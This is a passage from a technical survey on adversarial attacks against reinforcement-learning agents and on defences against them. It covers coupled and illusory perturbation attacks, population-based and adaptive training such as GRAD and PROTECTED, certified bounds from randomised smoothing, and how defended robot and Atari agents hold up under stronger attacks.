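Liang and colleagues usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. For the hopper, whose budget ε is 0.075, ε̄ is 0.015. If the attacker adds 0.06 to the reading of a joint angle, it must add between 0.045 and 0.075 at the next step. It needs ten steps to move from +0.075 to −0.075, while an uncoupled attacker can do it in one. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the coupling has no effect, because two perturbations within the budget never differ by more than 2ε.

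Attackers can also plan across time without this constraint. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, limits only the Euclidean length of each perturbation.

An uncoupled attacker can use every sequence of perturbations available to a coupled one, so the best coupled attack cannot do more damage than the best uncoupled attack. In practice, trained attackers can do more damage with the constraint than without it. Liang and colleagues varied ε̄ in attacks on a WocaR agent and found a strong attack at 0.02. When they raised ε̄ further, which loosened the constraint, the agent's return rose. The less constrained attackers must therefore have missed strong attacks that were available to them. Coupling makes these attacks easier to find by narrowing the search to steady perturbations.

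Steady perturbations can defeat an agent trained on erratic ones. Suppose, for example, that the agent averages its last ten position readings. Errors that alternate between +0.05 and −0.05 cancel out, but a constant error of +0.05 shifts the average by 0.05. A constant error is also harder to detect from the history, as with the attacker who always reported the robot two cells too far to the right. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the WocaR agent kept its balance under uncoupled attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones.

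A coupled attacker's choice depends on its last perturbation as well as the true state. McMahan and colleagues handle a similar dependence by adding what the attacker must remember to its state. They divide each time step into four moments, at which the attacker may change the true state, the observation, the action and the reward, and they record the earlier changes so that the later ones can depend on them. Coupled attacks can be handled the same way, by making the attacker's state the pair (s, p) of true state and last perturbation. Against a fixed policy, the attacker then faces an ordinary MDP again. In a grid of 100 cells with five possible perturbations, this MDP has 500 states instead of 100.

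An agent's memory can change which false observations are most useful to an attacker. Kaplowitz and colleagues describe an environment where one state always leads to the same next state, so an agent that remembers being in the first knows it is now in the second. They expect an attacker to use more of its false observations to make such an agent less certain of its current state.

### GRAD and its growing populations

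Liang and colleagues call their training method GRAD (game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defence). It treats training as a partially observable zero-sum game. ATLA's agent and attacker can chase each other in circles, whereas GRAD keeps every agent and attacker it has trained, following an algorithm called policy space response oracles. Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent plays against every attacker, and the program records the average returns in a table.
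2. The program computes a Nash equilibrium of this table, which consists of a mixture of agents and a mixture of attackers.
3. A new agent trains against attackers drawn from the attacker mixture and joins the agents.
4. A new attacker trains against agents drawn from the agent mixture and joins the attackers.

Training stops at an approximate equilibrium, when new policies on either side gain little against the other side's mixture.

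In the lamp example, alternating training cycles through four best responses, and GRAD would collect them all. Two are agents that press either the observed side or the opposite one, and two are attackers that either report the truth or swap the sides. At equilibrium, the agent and the attacker each pick one of their two policies at random, and the agent earns 5 on average, as much as the coin-flipping agent. This mixture is safe only if the attacker has no memory. An attacker that remembered the first button press could tell which policy it faced and make every later press wrong, so GRAD would have to add further policies.

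Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length, the actions are discrete, and each new policy is close to a true best response. Every round that falls short of equilibrium must add a new deterministic policy, and only finitely many exist. However, their number can be extremely large, and the proof does not cover robots with continuous torques.

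On five simulated robots, GRAD's average return under coupled attacks on observations was 45% higher than that of the strongest alternative. The alternatives included PA-ATLA agents trained on coupled attacks. GRAD also did well under uncoupled attacks. The next table gives returns under an attacker with a longer memory, who must keep each perturbation close to the average of the previous ten.

| Robot | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
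|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD had the highest return on every robot, though its lead on HalfCheetah was smaller than the standard deviation. It also trained for longer. GRAD took 10 million steps on the first three robots and 20 million on the other two, while the ATLA agents took 2 million or 10 million depending on the task's difficulty. The gains may therefore come as much from the extra training as from the populations.

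### Choosing among several policies after deployment

GRAD aims for one mixture of policies that is robust to every attacker. Liu and colleagues' method, PROTECTED, trains a small set of policies, and the agent learns after deployment which one suits the attack it faces.

The set should contain only non-dominated policies. Suppose policy A earns a reward of 100 under a weak attack and 20 under a strong one, while policy B earns 50 and 60. An agent that picks A or B with equal probability for each episode averages 75 and 40. A policy that earns 70 and 35 is dominated, because this mixture does better against both attacks. A policy that earns 80 and 50 is worth adding, since no mixture of A and B matches it against both.

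Training adds one policy at a time. Given policies π₁ to πₖ, it looks for the new policy π and the attacker ν that maximise

J(π, ν) − max over i of J(πᵢ, ν)

where J is the expected return. The attacker in this search doesn't try to do as much damage as possible. It looks for an attack that the new policy withstands much better than the existing ones do.

After deployment, the agent draws a policy at the start of each episode and updates the probabilities at the end, using a standard algorithm called EXP3. A policy's probability grows exponentially with the returns credited to it. If a policy had a 25% chance of being drawn and earned 0.6, it receives a credit of 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4, which makes up for the episodes in which the agent didn't try it. With K policies, T episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's average shortfall from the best single policy in the set is at most

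2H · √(K ln K / T)

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 20% of the highest possible return. In the experiments, the agent reliably identified the best policy within 800 episodes. The table gives the natural return, then the lowest return under four attacks, for WocaR and for PROTECTED with five policies.

| Robot | WocaR | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
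| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

The improvement under attack is large on Walker2d and Ant, but on Hopper and HalfCheetah it is small compared with the standard deviation between episodes, about 700. PROTECTED also earned more reward than the other methods on Ant when the attacker switched PA-AD on and off. Three policies were enough to beat the baselines, and training took about twice as long as for PA-ATLA or WocaR.

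The method needs an accurate return after each episode, and the agent must be able to fail in many episodes while it learns. That is acceptable for a robot in a simulator, which can fall a hundred times before it settles on a policy, but not for a real car that would crash as often.

Liu and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot in general learn efficiently which of all possible policies is best. If the attacker always shows the same observation and the reward comes only at the end, the agent may have to find one correct sequence of actions among 2^H. They therefore restrict the choice to a small set of policies.

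Their other result uses an environment that works like the lamps. At each step, the attacker can either report the observation correctly or swap the sides, which gives 2^H possible patterns, or 1,024 for a ten-step episode. Any set with fewer than 2^H policies falls at least 0.25 short of the best response to one of these patterns. That loss is minor out of a possible 10, so the theorem does not rule out a small set that is still useful.

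### Attacks that fit the environment's normal behaviour

One purpose of the budget is to keep the attack stealthy, as Sun and colleagues explain. But a sequence of small perturbations can still be conspicuous if the observed movements don't obey the laws of physics. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore limit detectability directly. Their attacker minimises the agent's return subject to

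KL( P_clean ‖ P_attacked ) ≤ δ

where each P is the distribution of everything the agent observes and does during an episode. If δ is 0, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no statistical test on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

They give an example with a single decision. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent earns 1 on average without an attack. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then observes state 1 in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, and will eventually notice. A perfect illusory attacker always lies in state 1 and lies half the time in state 2. The agent still observes state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so nothing looks unusual. Its average return falls to 1/6, which is five sixths of the damage done by always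 lying. (These returns fit a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 0.5 for the right action in state 2, and nothing for a wrong action.)

In longer episodes, each false observation must also fit the earlier ones and the agent's own actions, so the attacker has to remember the whole history. Franzmeyer and colleagues build a perfect attack by choosing a plausible false starting observation and computing how the environment would have developed from there, given the agent's actions. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the agent might balance the simulated pole while the real one falls.

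Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four control tasks, mainly with a Euclidean budget of 0.2. At a budget of 0.05, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the agent's observations, improved performance under older attacks by 61% on average, and ATLA improved it by 10%. At 0.2, the improvements were only 15% and 8%. However, a detector trained on clean episodes, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, caught the older attacks almost every time but rarely caught the learned illusory attacks (δ > 0). When the researchers counted every detected attack as harmless, the illusory attacks did the most damage.

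Ten people who watched videos of two simple tasks also recognised the older attacks easily, but judged illusory attacks much as they judged clean episodes. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The detector tests favour the attacker, who knew the environment's dynamics and adjusted δ to the detector's sensitivity. A better detector might catch attacks with δ above 0, but no detector that relies on the same observations can catch a perfect illusory attack, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also call for sensors that are harder to tamper with.

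### Attacks on observations and actions together

Some attackers can alter the agent's actions as well as its observations. In *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Erdem and Üre (2025) found that, on three simulated control tasks, training against one of these attacks usually gave poor protection against the other. When they gave a learned attacker control of both, it mostly perturbed observations, and agents trained against it did worse against either type of attack alone. Their method, ASA-PPO, gives the attacker's network two linked outputs. The first perturbs the observation, and the second takes that perturbation into account when it perturbs the action. Agents trained against this more balanced attacker withstood observation, action and mixed attacks better, but they coped less well with large changes in mass or damping than some simpler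 agents did.

The perturbations in these tests are proportional to the reading. At a strength of 0.05, the attacker can shift a reading of 2 by 0.1 but cannot shift a reading of 0, so the results are not comparable with results for a fixed budget per coordinate.

### When preparing for the full budget is enough

Defenders of the standard model can reply that its worst case already includes all the coupled attacks. For any given policy,

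worst-case value with free perturbations ≤ worst-case value with coupled perturbations

A policy that provably earns at least 3,000 under every attack within the budget also earns at least that much under every coupled attack, and under every illusory attack that stays within the budget. If the policy has no memory, the guarantee also holds against attackers with memory.

McMahan and colleagues give a strategic reason to prepare for the worst case. An attacker could mislead the defender about its methods and so provoke a defence that suits the attacker. A defence designed for known attacks also needs revision whenever someone invents a new one. A policy with a high worst-case value avoids both problems.

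Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, rely on the same containment. They study agents that must keep a safety cost below a limit while attackers use coupled perturbations. The training program estimates the highest cost that any action within reach of the ordinary budget could cause, much as WocaR estimates the lowest return, and needs no attacker to do so. On four tasks, the method reduced the safety cost under coupled attacks by a factor of up to 191. (The formula for the critic's training target contains a minimum where the definition of the worst-case cost has a maximum, presumably a misprint, since a minimum would estimate the lowest cost.)

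Their coupling constraint is also looser than Liang and colleagues' because ε̄ grows at every step by α times the size of the last perturbation. With ε = 0.075, α = 0.1 and an initial ε̄ of 0.015, an attacker who always perturbs by the full budget raises ε̄ by 0.0075 per step. After 18 steps, ε̄ reaches 2ε and the coupling has no further effect, so preparing for uncoupled attacks is reasonable here.

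The inequality is useful only if the worst-case value is exact or the estimate is a true lower bound. The learned attackers in ATLA and PA-ATLA guarantee neither. If they never find a steady push, the agent has no protection against one, even though it is within the budget. Liang and colleagues' tests suggest that WocaR's critic also misses some steady attacks. Training and testing against coupled attackers is therefore worthwhile because it makes these attacks easier to find.

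Even an exact worst case can lead to the wrong policy if real perturbations change slowly. Suppose a robot computes its speed from two position readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, with ε = 0.075 metres and ε̄ = 0.015 metres. Uncoupled perturbations can distort the difference between the readings by 0.15 metres, and so the speed by 1.5 metres per second. Coupled ones can distort the speed by only 0.15 metres per second. If the measured speed is 1 metre per second, an agent prepared for uncoupled attacks must allow that it may be standing still, while an agent that can count on the coupling can conclude that it is moving.

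Preparing for more attacks than will occur can also create the kind of unsolvable training task that Schott and colleagues warn about. This is rarely a problem at the small budgets common in Atari, where preparing for the full budget has little downside. On a robot, the full budget may include abrupt reversals that no policy could withstand. The coupling constraint makes the training task easier, but the agent is then protected only if the real attacker cannot reverse direction that quickly.

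## Proofs of robustness for a trained policy

A return measured under attack is only an upper limit on a policy's worst-case value, because a better attack may lower it further. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) trained a Freeway agent that adds random noise to its observations as a defence. It scored 34 without an attack and 32 under PGD with a budget of 0.05, but only 6.6 when the attack took the noise into account. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that ending this contest between attackers and defenders requires certificates, which are proofs that cover every attack within the budget.

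A certificate can cover the agent's action at one observation, its return in an episode, or its expected return. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 per step on a 100-step route, and a proof shows that no permitted perturbation can change its action at 99 of those steps. At step 10, the one remaining step, an attack can make it turn towards a staircase. The proof doesn't cover its actions there, because it never goes there without an attack. If it falls, it earns about 10. If the proof covered all 100 steps and the environment were deterministic, the robot would stay on the route and earn 100. In an environment with randomness, a bound on the expected return still allows bad episodes. For example, a robot that earns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth has an expected return of 90.

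### Counting certified actions

For SA-DQN, Zhang and colleagues report the action certification rate, the proportion of steps in a test episode at which convex relaxation proves that no perturbation in B(s) can change the agent's action.

The delivery robot is certified at 99% of its steps and can still lose nine tenths of its return. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that a low rate can be equally misleading. In Pong, an agent could be uncertified at many steps while the ball is far from its paddle and still lose few points.

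When Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL, they wanted to measure the worst-case return itself. Computing it exactly would require following every action an attack could cause at every step, and two possible actions at only 30 steps already produce about a billion different episodes. They instead used a greedy worst-case reward, which follows a single episode. At each step, interval bounds give the actions an attack might cause, and the agent takes the one with the lowest Q-value. The greedy worst-case reward is the sum of the rewards from that episode.

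This figure is only an estimate. Loose interval bounds can make it too low, as with WocaR's critic. It can also be too high, because a Q-value assumes that the agent acts normally afterwards. Suppose an attack can send a car either down a slow side road or onto a narrow bridge. The side road may have the lower Q-value, in which case the greedy calculation follows only that route, even though a second attack on the bridge could be fatal.

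Wu and colleagues exhaustively search a tree of possible episodes. They raise the perturbation budget gradually from zero, add a branch whenever a new action becomes possible, and take the lowest return in the tree as the bound. Pruning and stored results keep the tree manageable in some cases. The bound holds only for deterministic environments, and in Pong it was above zero only at small budgets.

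### How random noise limits an attacker

The search needs to know which actions an attack could cause, and Wu and colleagues work this out with randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of its observation and averages the resulting Q-values. An attacker can only shift the centre of the noise. If the shift is small compared with σ, the noisy copies look much the same as before and the averages barely move. The action cannot change if the Euclidean (l2) length of the perturbation is below

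radius = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The rescaling requires the range of the network's Q-values, and Sun, Gao and Weng show that the radius depends strongly on this range. With averages of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy copies, the radius is 0.007 if Q-values range from −10 to 10, and 0.086 if they range from −3.5 to 3.5. Sun and colleagues also warn that underestimating the range would exaggerate the radius. However, Wu and colleagues clip the network's outputs to the estimated range, so the proof holds for the clipped network.

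Sun, Gao and Weng avoid the problem by having each noisy copy vote for one action, so that p₁ and p₂ are shares of the vote. With σ = 0.1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.128. Allowing for sampling error with 100 copies reduces it to 0.076, and the maximum, from a unanimous vote, is 0.116. Their best agent's average radius was close to that maximum, at 0.113 in Freeway and 0.104 in Pong.

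These radii are small for images. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.1, spread evenly over an 84 × 84 frame, changes each pixel by about 0.3 of a brightness level. The proofs do not cover the common Atari attack with a budget of 1/255 per pixel, because its l2 norm can reach 0.33.

### A bound on the return

Kumar and colleagues certify the return directly and let individual actions change. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the result. The attacker has an l2 budget B for the whole episode and may spend it at the moments that matter most. If the agent achieves some result, such as winning a round, with probability p when nobody attacks, then under every such attack it achieves it with probability at least

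Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

For example, an agent that wins 95% of rounds with σ = 0.2 is guaranteed to win at least 74% if B is 0.2 and at least 36% if B is 0.4.

The proof for image classifiers does not directly apply to agents, because an agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has drawn, and the attacker can use this when choosing later perturbations. Kumar and colleagues prove that this adaptation does not weaken the bound. In the worst environment, the attacker does best by using its whole perturbation budget on one number in the first observation. The bound is exact for a one-step game in which the reward depends on whether that number is below a threshold after noise is added, so no better bound can hold for all environments.

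To bound the expected return, they apply the formula to many results at once. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the agent earns 1 for each step it survives, up to 200. The expected return is therefore the sum of 200 survival probabilities, each of which they bound separately. They estimate these probabilities from 10,000 episodes, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

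Wu and colleagues derived the same formula for percentiles of the return. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, object that Wu and colleagues' certificates assume an attacker who does not adapt, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem shows that the percentile bound also holds against one who does. Wu and colleagues' bound on the average return is much looser. If B is half of σ, it lowers the guaranteed average by 40% of the range between the lowest and highest possible returns, whereas the formula above lowers a 95% chance of winning only to 87%.

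Long episodes are the main difficulty. If an attacker can perturb the observation at each of H steps by an l2 norm of up to ε, the total budget is ε√H, so a budget of 0.005 per step becomes 0.25 over 2,500 steps. The bound must also hold even if one early perturbation ruins everything that follows. In a full game of Pong, a lost point hardly affects the next one, but the bound doesn't take this into account. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful certificates for a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, but none for the full game.

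### Training agents to tolerate the noise

A certificate is of little use if the noise it requires makes the agent play badly. Sun, Gao and Weng found that noise with σ = 0.1 cut an ordinary DQN's score in Pong from 21 to −20.8, and that agents trained with SA-DQN, RADIAL or WocaR lost every point. They blame earlier work for adding noise only after training, which is unfair to Kumar and colleagues, who trained their agents with noise. The test also put CROP at a disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues had recommended a σ of only 0.01 to 0.03 for Pong.

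S-DQN, a version of DQN, places a denoising network in front of a trained Q-network. Further training changes only the denoiser, which learns to restore clean frames from noisy ones and to keep the Q-network's outputs accurate. Without the denoiser, S-DQN lost every point in Pong. PPO agents tolerate noise better, so S-PPO needs no denoiser. It computes the action for several noisy copies of each observation and uses the median, both during and after training.

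The table compares agents exposed to the noise only after training with agents trained to handle it. The certified return is a lower bound on the median return for an l2 budget of 0.005 per step in the games and 0.01 on the robots. The attacked return is the lowest return under the attacks tested, with per-coordinate budgets of 0.05 and 0.075.

| Task | Agent | Natural | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
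| Pong | RADIAL, noise added later | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | S-DQN built on RADIAL | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| Freeway | RADIAL, noise added later | 22.2 | 19 | 21.8 |
| Freeway | S-DQN built on RADIAL | 33 | 28 | 32 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO, noise added later | 4,290 | 1,839 | 717 |
| Walker2d | S-PPO with SA-PPO's penalty | 4,566 | 4,420 | 4,026 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO, noise added later | 2,354 | 1,212 | 1,059 |
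| Hopper | S-PPO with SA-PPO's penalty | 2,894 | 2,661 | 1,523 |

Training policies to handle the noise raised the certified return on every task. Some returns under attack are below the certified ones, which is consistent with the certificates because the attacks were far larger than the certificates allow. On the hopper, a perturbation of 0.075 in all 11 coordinates has an l2 length of 0.25, which is 25 times the certified budget. In the games, the attacks were 840 times the budget. The policies also differ slightly, since the certified agent acts on one noisy observation per step and the attacked agent combines several.

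The RADIAL agent's certificate in Freeway has little value because the agent scores about 22 in every test, the same as a policy that walks forward regardless of what is on the screen.

Some published bounds for Road Runner are not proofs. With σ = 0.05 and the largest budget, B/σ is 5, so the bound on the median depends on the worst 0.00003% of noisy episodes. Sun, Gao and Weng sampled 1,000 episodes, which is too few to capture events that rare. For S-DQN built on an ordinary agent, they report bounds of 21,123, 18,067 and 18,001 at the three largest budgets. These numbers match what interpolating between the two lowest sampled returns would give if those returns were 21,200 and 18,000. Wu and colleagues note that for each σ there is a largest budget that can be certified, and these three budgets exceed it.

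### When certificate and attack use the same budget

Wu and colleagues compared their bounds with returns under PGD at the same l2 budgets, for agents from nine training methods. No return under attack fell below its bound. The bound from the full search equalled the return under attack over a wide range of budgets, so PGD had found the worst case at those budgets. RADIAL had the best certificates in Freeway, and SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation had the best in Pong. Some methods had the same return under attack but very different certificates. The comparison cannot show whether the attack missed a weakness in some of these agents or the bounds were loose for them.

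Kumar and colleagues found a wider gap in one-round Pong and CartPole, where their smoothed agents earned far more under attack than the certified return. The bound may be loose for these tasks, or the attack may have been weak. An attacker can compute the agent's average response to the noise but cannot know which noise the agent will draw. The certified return was still higher than what undefended agents earned under an actual attack, so the certificates are strong enough to be useful.

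### Certified bounds for agents that avoid risk

An expected return treats a policy that always earns 5 and one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability as equally good. In safety-critical work the first is usually preferable. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify

(1/β) · log( expected value of exp(β · return) ), with β < 0

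With β = −0.2, the steady policy scores 5 and the risky one 2.8. As β approaches 0, the measure becomes the ordinary expected return.

Their method extends the one by Mu and colleagues. It considers every probability distribution over episodes that is close enough to the unattacked one, instead of searching through attacks. This set includes every distribution an attacker can produce. Finding the minimum is a convex problem whose dual has only two unknowns. They solve the dual using simulated noisy episodes and add a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.

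Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, reasoning that the effects carry through the episode. That argument alone does not rule out worse attacks later. But for the l1 and l2 budgets that Li and colleagues tested, Kumar and colleagues' theorem implies that spreading the budget over later steps cannot change the distribution of episodes more than using it all on the first observation, so the assumption is harmless.

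They trained agents with different values of β on a moon-landing task, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem. Moderate risk aversion in training generally raised the certified bounds, even when the bounds were on the ordinary expected return. On the landing task, the bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8, where the policy became too cautious. In the maintenance problem, a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision, which may explain why risk aversion raises the bounds.

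The gains were clearest at large budgets, where they may have a simpler explanation. On the landing task, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. Even at a budget of 0.2, the noise distributions with and without an attack overlap by about 5%, so the bound depends almost entirely on the agent's worst episodes without an attack. Risk-averse training improves those episodes whether or not it makes the agent harder to fool. Li and colleagues ran no attacks that could distinguish between the two explanations.

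## Do the robustness gains survive stronger attacks?

On simulated robots, the published certificates cover much smaller perturbations than most defences claim to withstand. For larger perturbations, the evidence for a defence is that the attacks tried against it did little damage. This could be because the policy is robust or because the attacks were weak, and a single return under attack is not enough to tell which. Since 2020, however, researchers have attacked some of the same defended agents several times, with increasingly strong methods.

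### How a weak critic makes a policy look safe

The attack that Pattanaik and colleagues designed for robots uses the critic, the network that estimates Q-values during training. With the flaw in its gradient corrected, it repeats the update

ŝ ← Π[ ŝ − η · ∇Q(s, π(ŝ)) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to ŝ and η is the step size. Each step moves the observation towards one that leads to a worse action for the true state s, according to the critic.

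Suppose the permitted perturbations can move a hopper's torque anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. A torque of 0.2 makes it fall, while 0.6 only slows it down. A critic trained on few torques near 0.2 may wrongly rate 0.6 as worse. The attack then pushes the torque to 0.6, and the hopper keeps going. Its return under attack looks good, but the policy is as fragile as before. If the critic's estimates barely depend on the torque, their gradient is close to zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

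The PPO version of the attack, which searches for observations with a low V(ŝ), is also weak. In the 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, an undefended Humanoid agent had a return of 5,495 under this attack, slightly more than its 5,271 without an attack. Another attack cut the same agent's return to 884.

Zhang and colleagues therefore designed two attacks that do not depend on the critic from training. Robust Sarsa learns its own Q-values by running the finished policy and recording transitions (s, a, r, s′, a′), where a′ is the next action. It minimises the sum of

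[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first term fits Q to the policy's actual behaviour, as in the standard Sarsa algorithm. The second penalises sharp changes in Q when the action changes slightly, because these are often errors in the network that would mislead the attack. With actions scaled from 0 to 1, "near" can mean within 0.05. The attack then uses these Q-values in the update above.

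Robust Sarsa still cannot plan a series of perturbations that are harmful only in combination, because its Q-values estimate the return after one wrong action followed by normal behaviour.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches B(s) for the observation that shifts the mean action most, without using Q-values. SA-PPO's penalty reduces the same measure of shift during training, so against SA-PPO the attack mainly tests whether the penalty worked. The largest shift is not always the most harmful one. The undefended walker earned a reward of 4,620 without an attack, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under Robust Sarsa.

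An attacker can use MAD without access to the policy's weights. Zhang and colleagues (2021) also tested the snooping attack, an existing method that trains a second network to imitate the agent. They trained the imitator on 100 recorded episodes, computed perturbations against it and applied them to the real agent's observations. On HalfCheetah, this cut the undefended agent's return from 7,117 to 1,637, compared with 1,836 under ordinary MAD. On Ant, the imitator was a poorer substitute, and the return was 3,668, compared with 1,759 under ordinary MAD.

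### The same agents under four attacks

The learned attacks SA-RL and PA-AD followed in 2021. Sun and colleagues report the same agents' average returns over 50 episodes under each of the four attacks. The perturbation budgets were 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two robots. The ATLA agents they tested are recurrent and were also trained with the smoothness penalty.

| Robot | Agent | Natural | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
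|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Undefended | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | Undefended | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
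| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | Undefended | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,961 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | Undefended | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
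| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Much of the robustness that earlier papers reported did not survive PA-AD. On Ant, SA-PPO's return fell from 2,511 under SA-RL to −1,296 under PA-AD, and ATLA's fell almost as far. Testing SA-PPO only with weak attacks would have missed this vulnerability, since the policy earned 4,805 under the critic attack and 4,986 under random noise, both above its natural return.

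Still, SA-PPO scored higher than the undefended agent under every attack on every robot, though the size of its advantage varied. On Walker2d, the advantage shrank from 1,822 points under the SA-RL attack to 238 under PA-AD.

Comparisons between defences are less stable. On HalfCheetah, ATLA's return was about 2,000 points higher than SA-PPO's under the SA-RL attack but only 64 points higher under PA-AD, where ATLA's standard deviation was 1,548. Testing with SA-RL alone would have made training against an attacker look far better than smoothing on this robot.

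PA-ATLA held up best under PA-AD, but it had trained against that attack.

Sun and colleagues compared attacks on 13 undefended Atari agents. One attack, which Korkmaz proposed in 2020, adds momentum to the gradient search that makes the agent's preferred action less likely. Momentum lowered the return further on 12 of the 13 agents, mostly by a little, but PA-AD lowered it the most on all 13. The choice of target for the perturbation therefore mattered more than a stronger search. In Road Runner with a budget of 0.0005, for example, a DQN agent scored 17,012 without momentum, 15,823 with it and 0 under PA-AD.

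This is a reason for caution about a 2020 test in which Zhang and colleagues attacked their most robust SA-DQN agents with 50 steps of PGD instead of ten and found no further loss in performance. The longer search makes it less likely that PGD stopped too early. But both versions try only to change the agent's choice of action at the current moment, so neither tests the agent against an attacker that plans ahead.

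All these attacks also limit how much each pixel can change. Brightening a whole Pong frame by ten levels changes pixels by 10/255, ten times the 1/255 that SA-DQN was trained to withstand. A high return under PGD or PA-AD at 1/255 is no evidence that the agent would cope with a brighter screen, a tilted camera or a blurred image.

### A test with 2,328 attackers per agent

Learned attacks depend heavily on their training settings, and a badly tuned attacker makes a policy look safe, just as a weak critic does. In a September 2026 paper on a unified view of regularisation, Andam and colleagues reported by far the largest search for good settings. They trained 2,328 attackers against each of eight kinds of agent on each of three robots, and tested every attacker over 1,000 episodes. Earlier studies had used 30, 50 or 216 attackers.

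The last column of the table gives the number of agents, out of 24, to which each attack did the most damage.

| Attack | Settings | Attackers, with three seeds per setting | CPU-hours per agent | Most damaging for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 | 13 agents |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 | 8 agents |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 | 3 agents |

The search took 1,382 CPU-hours per agent and about 33,000 in total, or almost four years on one processor. The total excludes training the agents and running the preliminary attacks used to select them.

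Robust Sarsa was the oldest of the three attacks and took the least computation, yet it did the most damage to more than half of the agents. PA-AD had done the most damage to 14 of 16 agents in Sun and colleagues' table. Better tuning of Robust Sarsa is a likely reason for the difference, since Zhang and colleagues had tried only 30 settings for it. The agents also differed, and many of the margins were tiny. For example, the RADIAL agent on HalfCheetah earned between 4,028 and 4,037 under all three attacks.

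Similar returns under different attacks are useful evidence of robustness. RaC-SA, which adjusts the weight of the smoothness penalty during training, earned 4,983 on HalfCheetah without an attack, 4,802 under Robust Sarsa, 4,818 under SA-RL and 4,831 under PA-AD. These attacks search in different ways, so they are unlikely to miss the same large weakness for the same reason. RaC-Radial's returns on the same robot varied more, from 3,728 to 4,681, and testing it with Robust Sarsa alone would have missed a loss of nearly 1,000 points.

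When WocaR's worst-case term was used alone, the return on HalfCheetah collapsed to −89. With smoothing added, the return was 4,397. The published method already includes a smoothness term, so the collapse does not refute WocaR.

The results are mixed when compared with the returns that Liang and colleagues published. In the larger test, agents trained with the worst-case term and smoothing did slightly better than theirs on HalfCheetah and much better on Walker2d, despite facing many more attackers. On Hopper, they earned less than half as much return. These are different agents trained with different code, so the comparison is between methods and cannot show how the original agents would have done in the larger test.

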